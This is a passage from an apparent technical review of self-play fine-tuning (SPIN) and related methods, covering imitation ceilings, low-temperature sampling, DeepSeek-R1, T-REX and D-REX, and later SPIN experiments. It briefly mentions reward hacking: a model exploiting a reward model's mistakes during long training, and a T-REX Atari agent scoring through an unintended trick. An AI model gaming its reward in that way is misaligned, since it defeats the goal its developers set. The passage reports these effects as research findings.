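*Total variation* is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It is 0.5 at the start of the three-answer example. The proof for linear SPIN shows that if rewards must lie between $-R$ and $R$, the best reward is $R$ for every answer that the demonstrators give more often than the model does, and $-R$ for every answer that they give less often. In the example, the answer of quality 8 therefore gets the lowest reward, and the answer of quality 5 gets the highest.

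For the logistic loss, Li and colleagues start from the one-round formula of Chen and colleagues and prove that, for $\lambda \ge 1$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_h \,\|\, \pi_{t+1}) \le \Big(1 - \frac{1}{\lambda}\Big)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_h \,\|\, \pi_t).$$

At $\lambda = 2$, each round at least halves the distance, which is the same KL divergence that SFT minimizes. In the example it falls faster, from 0.82 to 0.21 and then to 0.05. Each distance in the table is zero only when the model matches the demonstrations, so switching variants can change how training proceeds but not its target. Li and colleagues conclude that such methods have a "capacity ceiling" set by what they imitate, and the scores of their own variant levelled off after the third round.

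### Whether training gets that far

These proofs assume that a network can represent the demonstrators' distribution exactly, and the one-round formula also assumes that each round finds the exact minimum of its loss. Real training doesn't come close to that minimum. If it did, a small $\lambda$ would keep the model from settling. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the first round would overshoot the demonstrators and take the average in the example from 6.5 to 4.89, the second would take it back to 6.5, and the average would keep alternating between the two. Below 0.5 the swings would grow. Values around 0.1 are common in DPO-style training, and they work only because each round ends long before it reaches the minimum. Chen and colleagues trained for two epochs, or passes through the data, per round.

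A model can therefore keep much of its advantage if training is gentle or brief. With $\lambda = 20$, one exact round would lower the average in the example only from 6.5 to 6.42. Stopping early can even give better results than either the original model or the demonstrators. Suppose the model and the demonstrators each give the right answer half the time, but the model gives wrong answer A 40% of the time and wrong answer B 10%, while the demonstrators do the reverse. One round at $\lambda = 2$ raises the right answer's probability to 56%, because the square root gives more weight to answers that both give fairly often. Further rounds lower it again towards 50%.

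Pretraining is another reason models exceed their demonstrators. A model learns facts and skills from an enormous amount of text before it sees any demonstrations, and a few thousand demonstrations can't replace all of that. The matching objective also applies only to the prompts in the dataset, so the ceiling argument doesn't cover other questions. A demonstrator who writes good answers about cooking may teach the model a helpful manner that it then uses to answer questions about chemistry, where it knows more than the demonstrator.

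### Cancelling individual mistakes

The third premise, that a model is as good as its average sample, holds only if users receive samples drawn from the model's unmodified probabilities. Most systems let developers lower the *temperature*, which makes probable tokens even more probable. At a temperature near zero, the model almost always picks the most probable token.

In the three-answer example, this makes the damage from SPIN more abrupt. The answer of quality 8 is the most probable at the start and after the first round, so a user who always gets the most probable answer sees no change. After the second round, the answer of quality 5 becomes the most probable, and the quality of the user's answer falls from 8 to 5.

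Sampling at a low temperature can also make a perfect imitator more accurate than its demonstrators. Suppose each demonstrator answers a factual question correctly 40% of the time, and the errors are spread evenly over six wrong answers. At temperature 1, the imitator is also right 40% of the time, but each wrong answer has a probability of only 10%. The right answer is therefore the most probable, and lowering the temperature makes it more likely. Choosing the most probable answer is in effect taking a majority vote among the demonstrators. But if all the errors were the same misconception, the most probable answer would be wrong.

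*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2024) works out when a model can score higher than the best of the people it imitates, which it calls *transcendence*. If every demonstrator is equally likely to have answered any given prompt, plain sampling can't achieve this, because the model's score is the average of the demonstrators' scores, which can't exceed the highest of them. Transcendence is possible at some low temperature exactly when the model's most probable answers score higher than the best demonstrator.

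Researchers tested the theory on chess by training transformers with 50 million parameters on games from the website Lichess. Each model was trained only on games by players rated up to a maximum of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The training data gave the moves as text, with no board and no ratings, and the models learned to predict what came next. Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three levels of strength. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. At normal temperature, neither was rated higher than the players it was trained on.

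Most of the gain came from a few positions. For the weakest players' model, the near-zero temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players usually play reasonable moves and lose through occasional blunders. Different players blunder in different ways, so no single blunder is the most probable move.

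The third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its data lacked diversity, and they found that moves in common positions varied less in the datasets with stronger players. A network of this size that isn't given the board position might also be unable to get much beyond 1500, whatever its training data. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

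It is uncertain how far this carries over to written answers. Zhang and colleagues found that lower temperatures also improved language models' scores on a reading-comprehension test, but that test has short answers that are either right or wrong, and they didn't compare the models with the people who wrote the training text. No two people write the same essay, though thousands of players may choose the same move in the same position. A low temperature will remove typos, since each typo is rarer than the correct spelling, but it is less likely to turn forty mediocre arguments into a good one. Zhang and colleagues say that the effect removes errors and is not evidence that a model can find solutions human experts couldn't.

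### Combining what different people know

In practice, demonstrators don't all answer the same questions. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies what a model can gain from this. The researchers built a large network of facts about fictional entities, so that no model could have seen the facts in pretraining, and simulated experts who each knew part of it. The experts wrote paragraphs of simple sentences, and a language model trained on those paragraphs had to complete the facts.

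In the first experiment, each expert knew 20% of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on data from 100 such experts completed over 80% of the facts correctly when it always chose the most probable token, which works like a vote among the experts. When it sampled at normal temperature, its accuracy stayed close to a single expert's 20%.

In the second experiment, the experts had specialities and wrote more often about subjects they knew. With enough experts, the model became almost perfectly accurate, even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts. Abreu and colleagues derive a condition for the case of two experts, $a$ and $b$. Let $q_a(x)$ be the average quality of $a$'s answers to prompt $x$, and $w(a \mid x)$ the share of answers to $x$ that come from $a$. For the model to beat both experts by plain sampling, it must be true that

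$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(q_a(x) - q_b(x))\,(w(a \mid x) - w(b \mid x))\big] > 0.$$

For a model to exceed each of the experts it imitates, the expert who is better on a prompt must tend to be the one who answers it. If lawyers answer the legal questions and doctors answer the medical ones, a model that imitates both will know more than any one of them.

A model can beat each contributor across all subjects in this way, but on any one prompt its plain samples are still only as good as the average answer in the dataset. This limit matters for self-play because SPIN compares the model's answer with the demonstration for the same prompt, which is the lawyer's answer on law and the doctor's on medicine.

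The third experiment tested whether a model could draw conclusions that no single expert could. One expert might know in which town a novelist was born, and another which river runs through that town, but neither could say which river runs through the novelist's birthplace. A model with a billion parameters, trained on all the single facts and on 80,000 combinations within one speciality, correctly answered 34% of such questions across specialities, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. It got over 60% when it could name the intermediate step (the town) before answering. The experts' text contained no answers to these questions, so the model did extend their knowledge, though modestly. However, the text consisted of template sentences about invented facts, and the experts' false beliefs were far tidier than people's.

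### Rewarding results

A training method that rewards good results has no reason to stop at the demonstrators' level. Li and colleagues analyse iterative DPO, in which a judge labels pairs of the model's own answers in every round. If the judge's preferences follow a reward $r$, an exact round gives the optimum familiar from DPO, with the current model as the reference policy:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

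If we use the quality scores from the three-answer example as the reward and set $\beta = 3$, the model's average score rises from 6.5 to 7.64 and then 7.91, approaching the best answer's score of 8. SPIN lowers the same model's average to 5.0. The demonstrators' probabilities don't appear in this formula, but the result now depends on the judge's scores.

Guo, Yang and colleagues at DeepSeek (2025) make the best-known case for leaving out human demonstrations. In *DeepSeek-R1*, they argue that a model trained to replicate human reasoning is "inherently capped" by the human examples and can't discover better ways to reason. More specifically, they argue that human solutions often omit steps such as checking a result or reconsidering an approach. These omissions have little to do with average quality. Even a flawless published proof can be a poor example of how to find a proof, because its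 author has removed the failed attempts.

They trained a model called R1-Zero without any SFT. For each question, the model produced 16 answers, and a program rewarded those that had the correct final result and the required format. The method then compared each answer's reward $r_i$ with the rewards of the other answers to the same question:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}.$$

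Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more probable and answers with a negative one less probable. If only correctness counts and 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer gets 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If 12 are right, these values become 0.58 and −1.73. The standard an answer must beat rises as the model improves, whereas in SPIN it stays fixed at the quality of the demonstrations.

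R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during this training. Taking a majority vote among its answers raised the score to 86.7%, another case of errors cancelling out. The 77.9% and 86.7% scores are both well above the average human competitor's.

The result shows that such gains don't require human reasoning traces. It is harder to say whether human traces would have held the model back, because that would require a comparison with the same base model trained on them with similar effort. The closest comparison in *DeepSeek-R1* is with an intermediate model, Dev1, which Guo and colleagues trained using thousands of examples of conversational, human-like reasoning. Dev1 was much better than R1-Zero at following instructions (71.7% against 46.6% on one benchmark) but worse at AIME (59.0% against 77.9%). Guo and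 colleagues attribute the weaker reasoning to the small number of examples, and the AIME score recovered to 74.0% after a further stage of reinforcement learning. The model seems to have learned its style of reasoning from the examples and its skill at mathematics mostly from the rewards.

R1-Zero also relied heavily on human text. Its base model was trained on a large amount of mathematics and code, which Guo and colleagues credit for its ability to produce plausible attempts. Some of those attempts have to be correct, because if all 16 answers to a question are wrong, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from that question.

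The method also depends on a reliable check of the result. For tasks without one, such as writing, Guo and colleagues went back to human-annotated examples for SFT. They used a preference-based reward model only in the last 400 steps of reinforcement learning, because longer training may lead the model to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

### Learning from ranked demonstrations

A model can do better than the demonstrations it is trained on, even poor ones, if somebody ranks them. It can learn from the ranking what makes some demonstrations better than others, and then do more of it.

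*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) turned this idea into a method called T-REX. It takes demonstrations ranked from worst to best and trains a network to give each moment of play a reward, so that better demonstrations have higher total rewards. The loss is again the Bradley–Terry loss, with those totals as the scores. Reinforcement learning then trains an agent to maximize the learned reward.

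T-REX was tested on eight Atari games. The demonstrations for each game were 12 recordings of partly trained agents, ranked by their true scores. The table gives results for five of the games, with an imitation method for comparison.

| Game | Best demonstration | Imitation | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 568 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 13 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 8 | 587 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 150 | 32,346 |
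| Hero | 13,235 | 2,167 | 0 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games, while the imitation method fell below the average demonstration in all of them. In Breakout, one of the eight games, automatic "human is better" labels did harm in the experiments of Ibarz and colleagues. Those labels counted weak demonstrations as winners because a human had played them, whereas T-REX counts a weak demonstration as a winner only against a weaker one.

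T-REX's successes were uneven. In Hero the agent scored nothing. Its enormous score in Q*bert came from repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge, a trick that appears in none of the demonstrations, and the learned reward was a poor guide to high scores in that game. Trained on recordings of human novices, T-REX beat the best of them in three of five games. It tolerated errors in the ranking, coping with about 15% of pairs in the wrong order in a simulated robot task. When paid online workers ranked the demonstrations, they were right 63% to 88% of the time, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of eight games.

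*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduces D-REX, a follow-up method that doesn't need the ranking. D-REX first trains an agent to imitate the demonstrations, then adds increasing amounts of random noise to the agent's actions and ranks the noisier play as worse. Like SPIN, it produces preference labels without a judge, but in D-REX both sides of each comparison come from the same imitator, so authorship can't explain the difference between them.

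Brown, Goo and Niekum also prove when a learner is sure to beat the demonstrator. In simplified notation, the condition is

$$J_{\text{best}} - J_{\text{demo}} > \epsilon_{\text{policy}} + \frac{2\,\epsilon_{\text{reward}}}{1-\gamma}.$$

The left side is the gap between the best possible performance and the demonstrator's. On the right, $\epsilon_{\text{policy}}$ measures how far the learner's behaviour is from the best behaviour, and $\epsilon_{\text{reward}}$ is the largest error in the learned reward at any moment. The factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. A worse demonstrator is easier to beat if the learned reward is accurate. It must be very accurate, because at $\gamma = 0.99$ an $\epsilon_{\text{reward}}$ of only 0.01 adds 2 to the right side.

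*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) points out that performance may not fall steadily as noise increases, especially in complex tasks, and that an agent may reach situations that the demonstrations used to learn the reward didn't cover. Both objections seem stronger for text. Random noise would garble a good answer, and a reward model trained on pairs of good and garbled answers would mostly learn to recognize fluent writing, which the language model already produces.

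### The limit that remains

A model trained on human text can outdo the people who wrote it. But on the prompts that the demonstrations cover, a matching objective leads towards a model whose plain samples are only as good as the average demonstration. A model may stay above that level because training stops early, or exceed it because a low temperature cancels scattered errors, but nothing in the loss preserves the advantage. If the model starts out better than its demonstrations, matching them more thoroughly eventually makes it worse.

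The fourth premise, that the demonstrations stay fixed, is the easiest to change deliberately. Chen and colleagues identify a changing target as a way to exceed the ceiling they describe. In the three-answer example, suppose a perfect judge compared each demonstration with a sample from the original model and kept the better of the two. The average quality of the target would rise from 5.0 to 7.16, above the model's average of 6.5, and the same matching objective would then improve the model. If the judge often preferred the worse answer, the new target could be worse than the old one.

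## Whether self-play training gets worse in later rounds

In the three-answer example, the model started better than its demonstrators, and SPIN made it worse in every round. Most real experiments with SPIN start from a model weaker than its demonstrations. For such a model, the matching objective should make scores rise and then level off. This happened in some experiments, but in others scores rose for two or three rounds and then fell. Inverted pairs are one of several possible explanations for the fall.

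### The original experiment

Chen and colleagues ran four rounds of self-play training on Zephyr-7B-SFT, a chat model that Hugging Face made by fine-tuning Mistral-7B on the dataset UltraChat200k. They drew 50,000 prompts from the same dataset and trained for two epochs per round. From the second round on, they added the previous round's samples to the new ones, for a total of 100,000 pairs. The model's average score on six tests from the Open LLM Leaderboard rose from 58.14 to 63.16, but the gains shrank from 2.66 points in the first round to 1.32, 0.85 and 0.19 in the next three. Another epoch of ordinary supervised fine-tuning lowered the starting model's average to 57.23.

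Two tests account for more than three quarters of the improvement. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 26.76% to 38.97%. The score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, rose from 43.73 to 54.90, with all of the gain in the first two rounds. The score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, fell by about one point overall.

The scores levelled off partly because of changes to the training settings. Chen and colleagues cut the learning rate to a fifth for the last two rounds, and in the final round they raised $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 5.0. With a larger $\lambda$, the weight on a pair drops after a much smaller change in the two answers' probabilities, so the model changes less. The last gain of 0.19 therefore doesn't show that SPIN couldn't have improved the model further, or that scores would have stayed up without these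 changes.

Some of the answers that Chen and colleagues publish are less reassuring than the averages. One prompt is a question about how economic growth in Horsham, an English town, compares with that of its neighbours. The demonstration contains a disclaimer about having no access to recent data and a recommendation to use official statistics. After two rounds, the model's answer also contains a disclaimer about recent data, but the town's name appears as "horsesham". After three, the answer includes the disclaimer and then cites a 2019 PwC report, with projected growth of 2.3% a year for Horsham and 2.8% for the South East. One round of training had removed such exact figures in the Southampton example, but here they appear in the third round, after a disclaimer that the model could have copied from the demonstrations.

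### Later experiments

In *SPACE*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) reran SPIN for five rounds from both Zephyr-7B-SFT and plain Mistral-7B to compare it with their own loss. *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, which has the same first author, reports a similar comparison for another new loss, using a slightly different set of ten tests. Li and colleagues ran SPIN for three rounds on two Qwen3 models and an instruction-following Mistral-7B, and repeated the training with five random seeds. All of these experiments used 50,000 UltraChat examples.

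Two other papers used different data. In *DRIFT*, Liao, Song and Lu trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to summarize news and conversations, and measured ROUGE-1, which counts the words a summary shares with the reference summary. In *Formula SPIN*, Xie (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write spreadsheet formulas, and counted how often a formula matched the reference exactly.

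The table gives SPIN's results by round. The rows for Li and colleagues show averages over the four tests they report. Scores can be compared only within a row, because the tests differ between rows.

| Experiment | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, Zephyr-7B | 58.14 | 60.80 | 62.12 | 62.97 | 63.16 | – |
| *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, Zephyr-7B | 38.56 | 40.07 | 39.84 | 41.14 | 40.92 | 40.62 |
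| *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, Mistral-7B | 42.51 | 42.60 | 42.52 | 42.30 | 41.30 | 42.32 |
| Wang and colleagues, Zephyr-7B | 44.88 | 46.69 | 47.53 | 48.25 | 47.78 | 47.26 |
| Wang and colleagues, Mistral-7B | 48.42 | 48.51 | 47.82 | 49.33 | 48.61 | 48.57 |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | 63.24 | 64.00 | 64.43 | 64.78 | – | – |
| Li and colleagues, Mistral-7B | 63.16 | 64.19 | 64.36 | 64.47 | – | – |
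| Li and colleagues, Qwen3-14B | 72.91 | 72.97 | 73.44 | 73.35 | – | – |
| Liao and colleagues, summaries | 44.00 | 46.03 | 46.14 | 46.11 | 44.86 | – |
| Xie, formulas | 68.2 | 68.5 | 71.9 | 71.1 | 70.6 | – |

In the original run on Zephyr, the average was still rising slightly in the fourth and last round. In the two later runs on Zephyr, it peaked in the third round and then fell by between half a point and one point. The summaries got clearly worse in the fourth round, and the formulas got clearly worse from the third round on. Li and colleagues found mostly small gains, but they ran only three rounds, so they could not have seen a decline that begins in the fourth.

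An average can also hide larger changes in the scores that make it up. In the Zephyr run of SPIN from *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, the score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as a minimum word count, rose from 14.46 after the third round to 22.88 after the fifth. Over the same two rounds, the average of the other nine tests fell from 44.10 to 42.59, which erased nearly all of the earlier gain over the starting average of 42.53. The MMLU score alone fell by more than four points.

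### Machine-written demonstrations

OpenAI's models generated UltraChat, so we can't tell from the runs on it what happens when people write the demonstrations. The chosen answer in the Southampton example begins with "I don't have access to current data", a chatbot's disclaimer that few people would start with if a visitor asked them about the local buses.

When Zephyr is the starting model, SPIN on UltraChat is best understood as learning from a stronger model. This fits the early gains and suggests that most pairs correctly labeled the UltraChat answer as the better one. Qwen3 appeared in 2025, two years after UltraChat, and Qwen3-14B may well write better answers than the UltraChat ones it was trained to imitate. If so, many of its pairs labeled the worse answer as better, yet its average score still rose by 0.4 points.

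That result is weaker evidence than it looks, because all four of Li and colleagues' tests are multiple-choice. Such tests usually compare the probabilities a model assigns to the given options, so the model could start writing shorter or duller answers without lowering its score. Chen and colleagues did test written answers, using a chat benchmark called MT-Bench. The score rose from 5.94 to 6.78 over three rounds, but they report no MT-Bench score for the fourth.

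Liao and colleagues come closer to training on human demonstrations, because 15,000 of their 82,000 training examples are from SAMSum, a dataset of conversations with summaries written by people. SPIN also got worse in later rounds on their data, so the decline isn't peculiar to UltraChat.

### Whether inverted pairs fit the pattern

Inverted pairs alone don't easily explain a rise followed by a fall. As a model's answers approach the quality of its demonstrations, more pairs become inverted and the average push towards quality weakens. The push reaches zero when the model matches the demonstrations and turns negative only if the model surpasses them. The model that Yang and colleagues trained never matched UltraChat, since their judge rated only about 30% of its answers as equal or better in each round. The average push was therefore still towards quality, unless the inverted pairs had much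 larger quality gaps than the others.

A model can get worse in later rounds without ever having become better than the demonstrators, if it makes different mistakes from theirs. In an earlier example, one round raised the probability of the right answer from 50% to 56%, and further rounds moved it back towards 50%. Something similar could happen to benchmark scores, but nobody measured whether it did in these experiments.

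The declines in ROUGE-1 and exact match also do not fit this explanation. Both measures reward closeness to the reference answers, so if SPIN had pulled the models too strongly towards poor references, both scores should have gone up while the quality of the answers went down.

### The vanishing gap

*Triplets Better Than Pairs* and Wang and colleagues both conclude that the SPIN loss itself makes training unstable. If the model's answer becomes identical to the demonstration, the two implicit rewards are equal, and the loss for that pair is $\ell(0) = \log 2$ whatever the model does. Any policy is therefore optimal for that pair.

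The argument explains why training would stall better than why it would make the model worse. A constant loss has a gradient of zero, so a pair of identical answers doesn't change the model. If the two answers differ but come from the same distribution, the loss isn't constant, but the convexity proof behind the ceiling theorem shows that the model minimizes its average loss by staying as it is. Any harm would have to come from sampling noise in a finite dataset. That is conceivable, because these experiments used the RMSProp optimizer, which divides each gradient by its recent size. When the useful part of the gradient shrinks, RMSProp can turn the remaining noise into steps of normal size.

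Wang and colleagues found that the gap between the implicit rewards of demonstrations and samples grew during SPIN's first round. Li and colleagues found that the size of SPIN's gradient fell during training from around 10,000 to around 0.0001. If the demonstrations and samples had been identical, the gradient would have been small from the start. Its fall suggests instead that the model had learned to tell them apart with great confidence, which shrinks each pair's weight in the gradient. At a reward gap of 10, for instance, that weight is only 0.00005.

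### Two losses that don't go flat

The new loss in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, called T-SPIN, brings in a third answer, $y_0$, which the original model wrote before any self-play:

$$L_{\text{T-SPIN}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(\alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_h \mid x) - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_m \mid x)\big) + \beta\,\ell\big(\alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_m \mid x) - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_0 \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

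The first term trains the model to prefer the demonstration $y_h$ to the latest sample $y_m$, as in SPIN. The second trains it to prefer $y_m$ to the original model's answer $y_0$. Even if $y_m$ becomes identical to $y_h$, it will usually still differ from $y_0$, so the model can keep learning from the second term. In the experiments, $\alpha$ was 1, and $\beta$ was 0 in the first round and 0.1 afterwards. The second term repeats the shortcut in a new form, because it labels the newer model's answer as better than the older one's without comparing them.

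SPACE instead asks about each answer separately: did it come from the demonstrations or from the model? With $r_\theta(y) = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\theta_t}(y \mid x)\big)$ and $\mu$ samples per demonstration, the loss is

$$L_{\text{SPACE}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma_\mu\big(r_\theta(y_h)\big) + \mu \log \sigma_{1/\mu}\big(-r_\theta(y_m)\big)\Big], \qquad \sigma_\mu(z) = \frac{1}{1+\mu e^{-z}}.$$

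Wang and colleagues mostly used $\mu = 1$. With this setting, if the two answers in a pair are identical and so have the same value of $r$, the SPACE loss is $-\log\sigma(r) - \log\sigma(-r)$. This is 1.39 at $r = 0$ and 2.25 at $r = 2$ or $r = -2$. The SPACE loss is therefore lowest at $r = 0$, where the model is unchanged, whereas the SPIN loss for identical answers is the same at every $r$.

The SPACE and T-SPIN losses both keep the demonstrations as the target. Wang and colleagues prove that the SPACE loss is at its optimum when the model reproduces the demonstrators' distribution, and that a model that reaches this optimum will stay there. T-SPIN always ranks the demonstration highest.

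With these losses, the average score rose in each of the five rounds. On Zephyr, T-SPIN went from 39.75 after the first round to 43.47 after the fifth, and SPACE went from 47.42 to 49.00. Li and colleagues tested SPACE independently and found a smaller advantage over SPIN. After three rounds, SPACE was ahead by 0.3 to 0.9 points on their models, compared with 2.5 points on Mistral in Wang and colleagues' own test.

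These results are the best evidence against inverted pairs as the main cause of SPIN's decline on UltraChat. T-SPIN and SPACE train on pairs with the same labels, including the wrong ones, and they don't decline. DRIFT, which Liao and colleagues propose, also keeps the labels, but it removes the words that the two answers share and trains on the rest. Its ROUGE-1 score rose in all four rounds, from 47.29 to 48.74. If wrong labels had been enough to cause the decline, these methods should have declined too.

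Another way to steady SPIN is to change the rejected answers while keeping the demonstrations as the chosen ones. According to Wang and colleagues, *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (Alami and colleagues, 2024) samples the rejected answers from a geometric mixture of earlier models. Such a mixture multiplies the models' probabilities, each raised to some power, so it favours answers to which all of the models give high probability. The rejected answers then change more slowly from round to round, which should reduce the overshooting that a small $\lambda$ can cause.

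### Implicit reward and probability

*Triplets Better Than Pairs* gives a second reason for SPIN's decline. SPIN's implicit reward measures how much an answer's probability has changed since the last round, but the model generates text according to the probability itself. If a demonstration's log-probability rises from −120 to −110 while a sample's falls from −60 to −62, the demonstration has the higher reward, but the sample is still far more probable. In nearly half of the examples in SPIN's second round, the demonstration had a higher reward but a lower log-likelihood than the sample.

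This is a fault if the human demonstrations are better than the model's answers, because the model then needs more training, but not if the model's answers are better, because it has kept the better answers.

More worryingly, Wang and colleagues observed that SPIN made the demonstrations less probable in the first round. The gap in implicit reward grew only because the samples lost probability faster. When both answers in a pair become less probable, answers that appear in no pair must become more probable. The implicit rewards of the paired answers don't show whether these other answers are good or bad.

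Two comparisons test how much the mismatch and the vanishing gap contribute to the decline. Wang and colleagues built a self-play version of SimPO, a loss that scores an answer by its average log-probability per token and uses no reference policy. This version has hardly any mismatch, yet its GSM8K accuracy on Zephyr fell from 34.33% after the first round to 23.05% after the fifth, below the starting model's 25.85%. Scores can therefore fall even with hardly any mismatch. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* removed the term with $y_0$ from T-SPIN, leaving a loss that, like SPIN's, goes flat when the two answers are identical. The average score dipped in the second round and then climbed to 41.63, 41.64 and 41.79, so a loss that can go flat doesn't always bring a late decline.

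### Repetition, settings and noise

SPIN uses the same prompts and demonstrations in every round. With two epochs per round, the fifth round includes the model's ninth and tenth passes over them. Repetition hurts plain SFT. In the summarization experiment, a second epoch lowered the ROUGE-1 score from 44.00 to 43.71, and another epoch also lowered the leaderboard average in Chen and colleagues' experiments. SPIN's average update early in a round is close to the SFT gradient, so it may well have the same weakness. But T-SPIN, SPACE and DRIFT repeat their data in the same way, and Chen and colleagues found that extra epochs within SPIN's first round did no harm.

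Differences in settings may explain why scores kept rising in the original experiments but not in the Zephyr reruns. Chen and colleagues slowed training in later rounds and mixed in the previous round's samples. The two reruns used 50,000 new samples each round, and their descriptions mention neither a lower learning rate nor a larger $\lambda$. A model that keeps making large updates after it has learned most of what the data offers could easily drift. But Xie used a schedule much like the original one for the formulas, and plain SPIN still got worse there.

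The declines are also small compared with the noise. On all eight tests that the two Zephyr reruns share, the scores after the third round are identical to the second decimal, so the two papers probably evaluated the same model and should count as one experiment rather than two. Their scores differ again after that, and by the fifth round one reports 22.88 on IFEval and the other 11.75. IFEval has about 500 prompts, so a score near 20% has a standard error of about 1.8 points, and most of the 11-point gap must come from the training or from how the researchers ran the test.

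The starting scores on IFEval are also odd. Zephyr-7B-SFT scores 2.76, but Mistral-7B, which Hugging Face fine-tuned to make it, scores 23.63. Fine-tuning on chat data shouldn't make a model this much worse at following instructions, so the prompt format may have affected the result. A ten-test average that includes this score can rise or fall by a point for reasons unrelated to the quality of the answers.

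Noise is less likely to explain the drop for summaries, where the average score over five datasets stayed almost level for three rounds and then fell by 1.25 points in the next.

### Spreadsheet formulas

Xie's experiment provides the most direct evidence about inverted pairs, because a program can check whether a formula works. The references come from NL2Formula, a dataset of about 70,000 questions about tables, each with a formula. Xie inspected 500 references and found that 18.3% could be shorter or more idiomatic. One adds up five cells by name where the model writes `SUM(A1:A5)`. For a DPO baseline, Xie checked the results of both formulas in each pair and had GPT-4.1 choose when the results were equal. The model's formula was better in 28.8% of the pairs.

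Plain SPIN rejects every formula that the model writes, including correct ones. The same form can even be the chosen response in one pair and the rejected response in another, depending on how the reference happens to be written. Xie's method, FormulaSPIN, runs each formula and sorts it:

| The model's formula | Share of samples, first round | Weight as a rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to the reference | 71.4% | 0 |
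| Different, with the same result | 12.5% | up to 0.25 |
| Different, with a wrong result | 11.5% | 1 |
| Doesn't run | 4.6% | 0 |

FormulaSPIN uses some correct formulas as rejected answers, but gives them a low weight. Xie argues that the references are usually tidier than the alternatives, and that mildly preferring them keeps the model from becoming verbose. FormulaSPIN's exact match rose to 74.9% over four rounds, while plain SPIN's peaked at 71.9% and ended at 70.6%. On formulas from a different source, FormulaSPIN levelled off at about 69%.

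Exact match rewards imitation of the references, clumsy ones included. Execution accuracy, the share of formulas that give the right result, is a better measure of quality:

| Training | Exact match | Execution accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 68.2% | 81.1% |
| Plain SPIN | 70.6% | 82.4% |
| Correct formulas never rejected | 70.1% | 86.9% |
| Correct formulas rejected at a low, adaptive weight | 74.9% | 87.1% |

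When Xie stopped rejecting correct formulas, execution accuracy was 4.5 points higher than with plain SPIN, and exact match was about the same. One would expect this result if plain SPIN had been penalizing good answers for their style. But the change also removed formulas that don't run, which Xie thinks destabilize training, so part of the gain may have come from that.

The finer differences are also open to doubt. The adaptive weight depends on the mix of correct and wrong formulas, and by Xie's counts it would have stayed between about 0.13 and 0.14 in all four rounds. Yet a fixed weight of 0.10 gave an exact match of only 72.3%, 2.6 points lower than the adaptive weight, and an execution accuracy of 85.4%. A difference of 0.03 or 0.04 in the weight seems too small to explain that gap in exact match. Xie also reports FormulaSPIN's first-round exact match as 70.1% in one table and 68.5%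 in another. The gain of 4.5 points is large enough to take seriously, but it needs to be replicated by somebody else.

### An experiment that would decide

To find out whether inverted pairs cause the late decline, one would have to measure the inversion rate in every round and then change only the inverted pairs. A judge who doesn't know which answer is the demonstration would compare the two answers in each pair, in both orders. Five versions of SPIN would then run from the same starting model, with the same learning rate and the same $\lambda$ in every round:

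| Version | If the late decline disappears |
|---|---|
| Plain SPIN | the decline was noise or a matter of settings |
| Inverted pairs removed | inverted pairs may be the cause |
| Equally many pairs removed at random | a smaller dataset was enough |
| A better answer replaces the demonstration in each inverted pair | the quality of the demonstrations was the cause |
| New prompts and demonstrations in every round | repetition was the cause |

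The random removal is needed as a control because dropping inverted pairs also shrinks the dataset. The randomly removed pairs should match the inverted pairs in topic and length, since a model tends to beat the demonstrations more often on some kinds of prompt than on others. The demonstrations should be human-written, and the evaluation should include written answers to new prompts. Adding a second starting model that is clearly better than the demonstrations would test the stronger prediction that quality falls from the first round.

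The experiment would need a modest amount of computing. One round took Wang and colleagues about four hours on a machine with eight H100 processors. Running five versions, each with five rounds and five random seeds, would take about three weeks per starting model on such a machine, not counting the judge's computing time.

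## What it means for a model's answer to be better

The experiment above depends on a judge who can tell which answer in each pair is better. Two competent judges may disagree because they value different things. The quality score $q(x,y)$ in the definition of an inverted pair stands for whatever the judge values, so the same dataset can have different inversion rates for different judges.

### Senses of "better"

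Suppose somebody asks how high Ben Nevis is. One answer is just "1,345 metres", and another gives the height as 1,435 metres in a friendly paragraph about the weather and the best-known paths. The short answer is correct, but a rater who doesn't check the figure may well prefer the paragraph. *Style Over Substance* (2025) similarly found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. If a person wrote the short answer and a model wrote the paragraph, whether a rater called the pair inverted could depend on whether they checked the figure.

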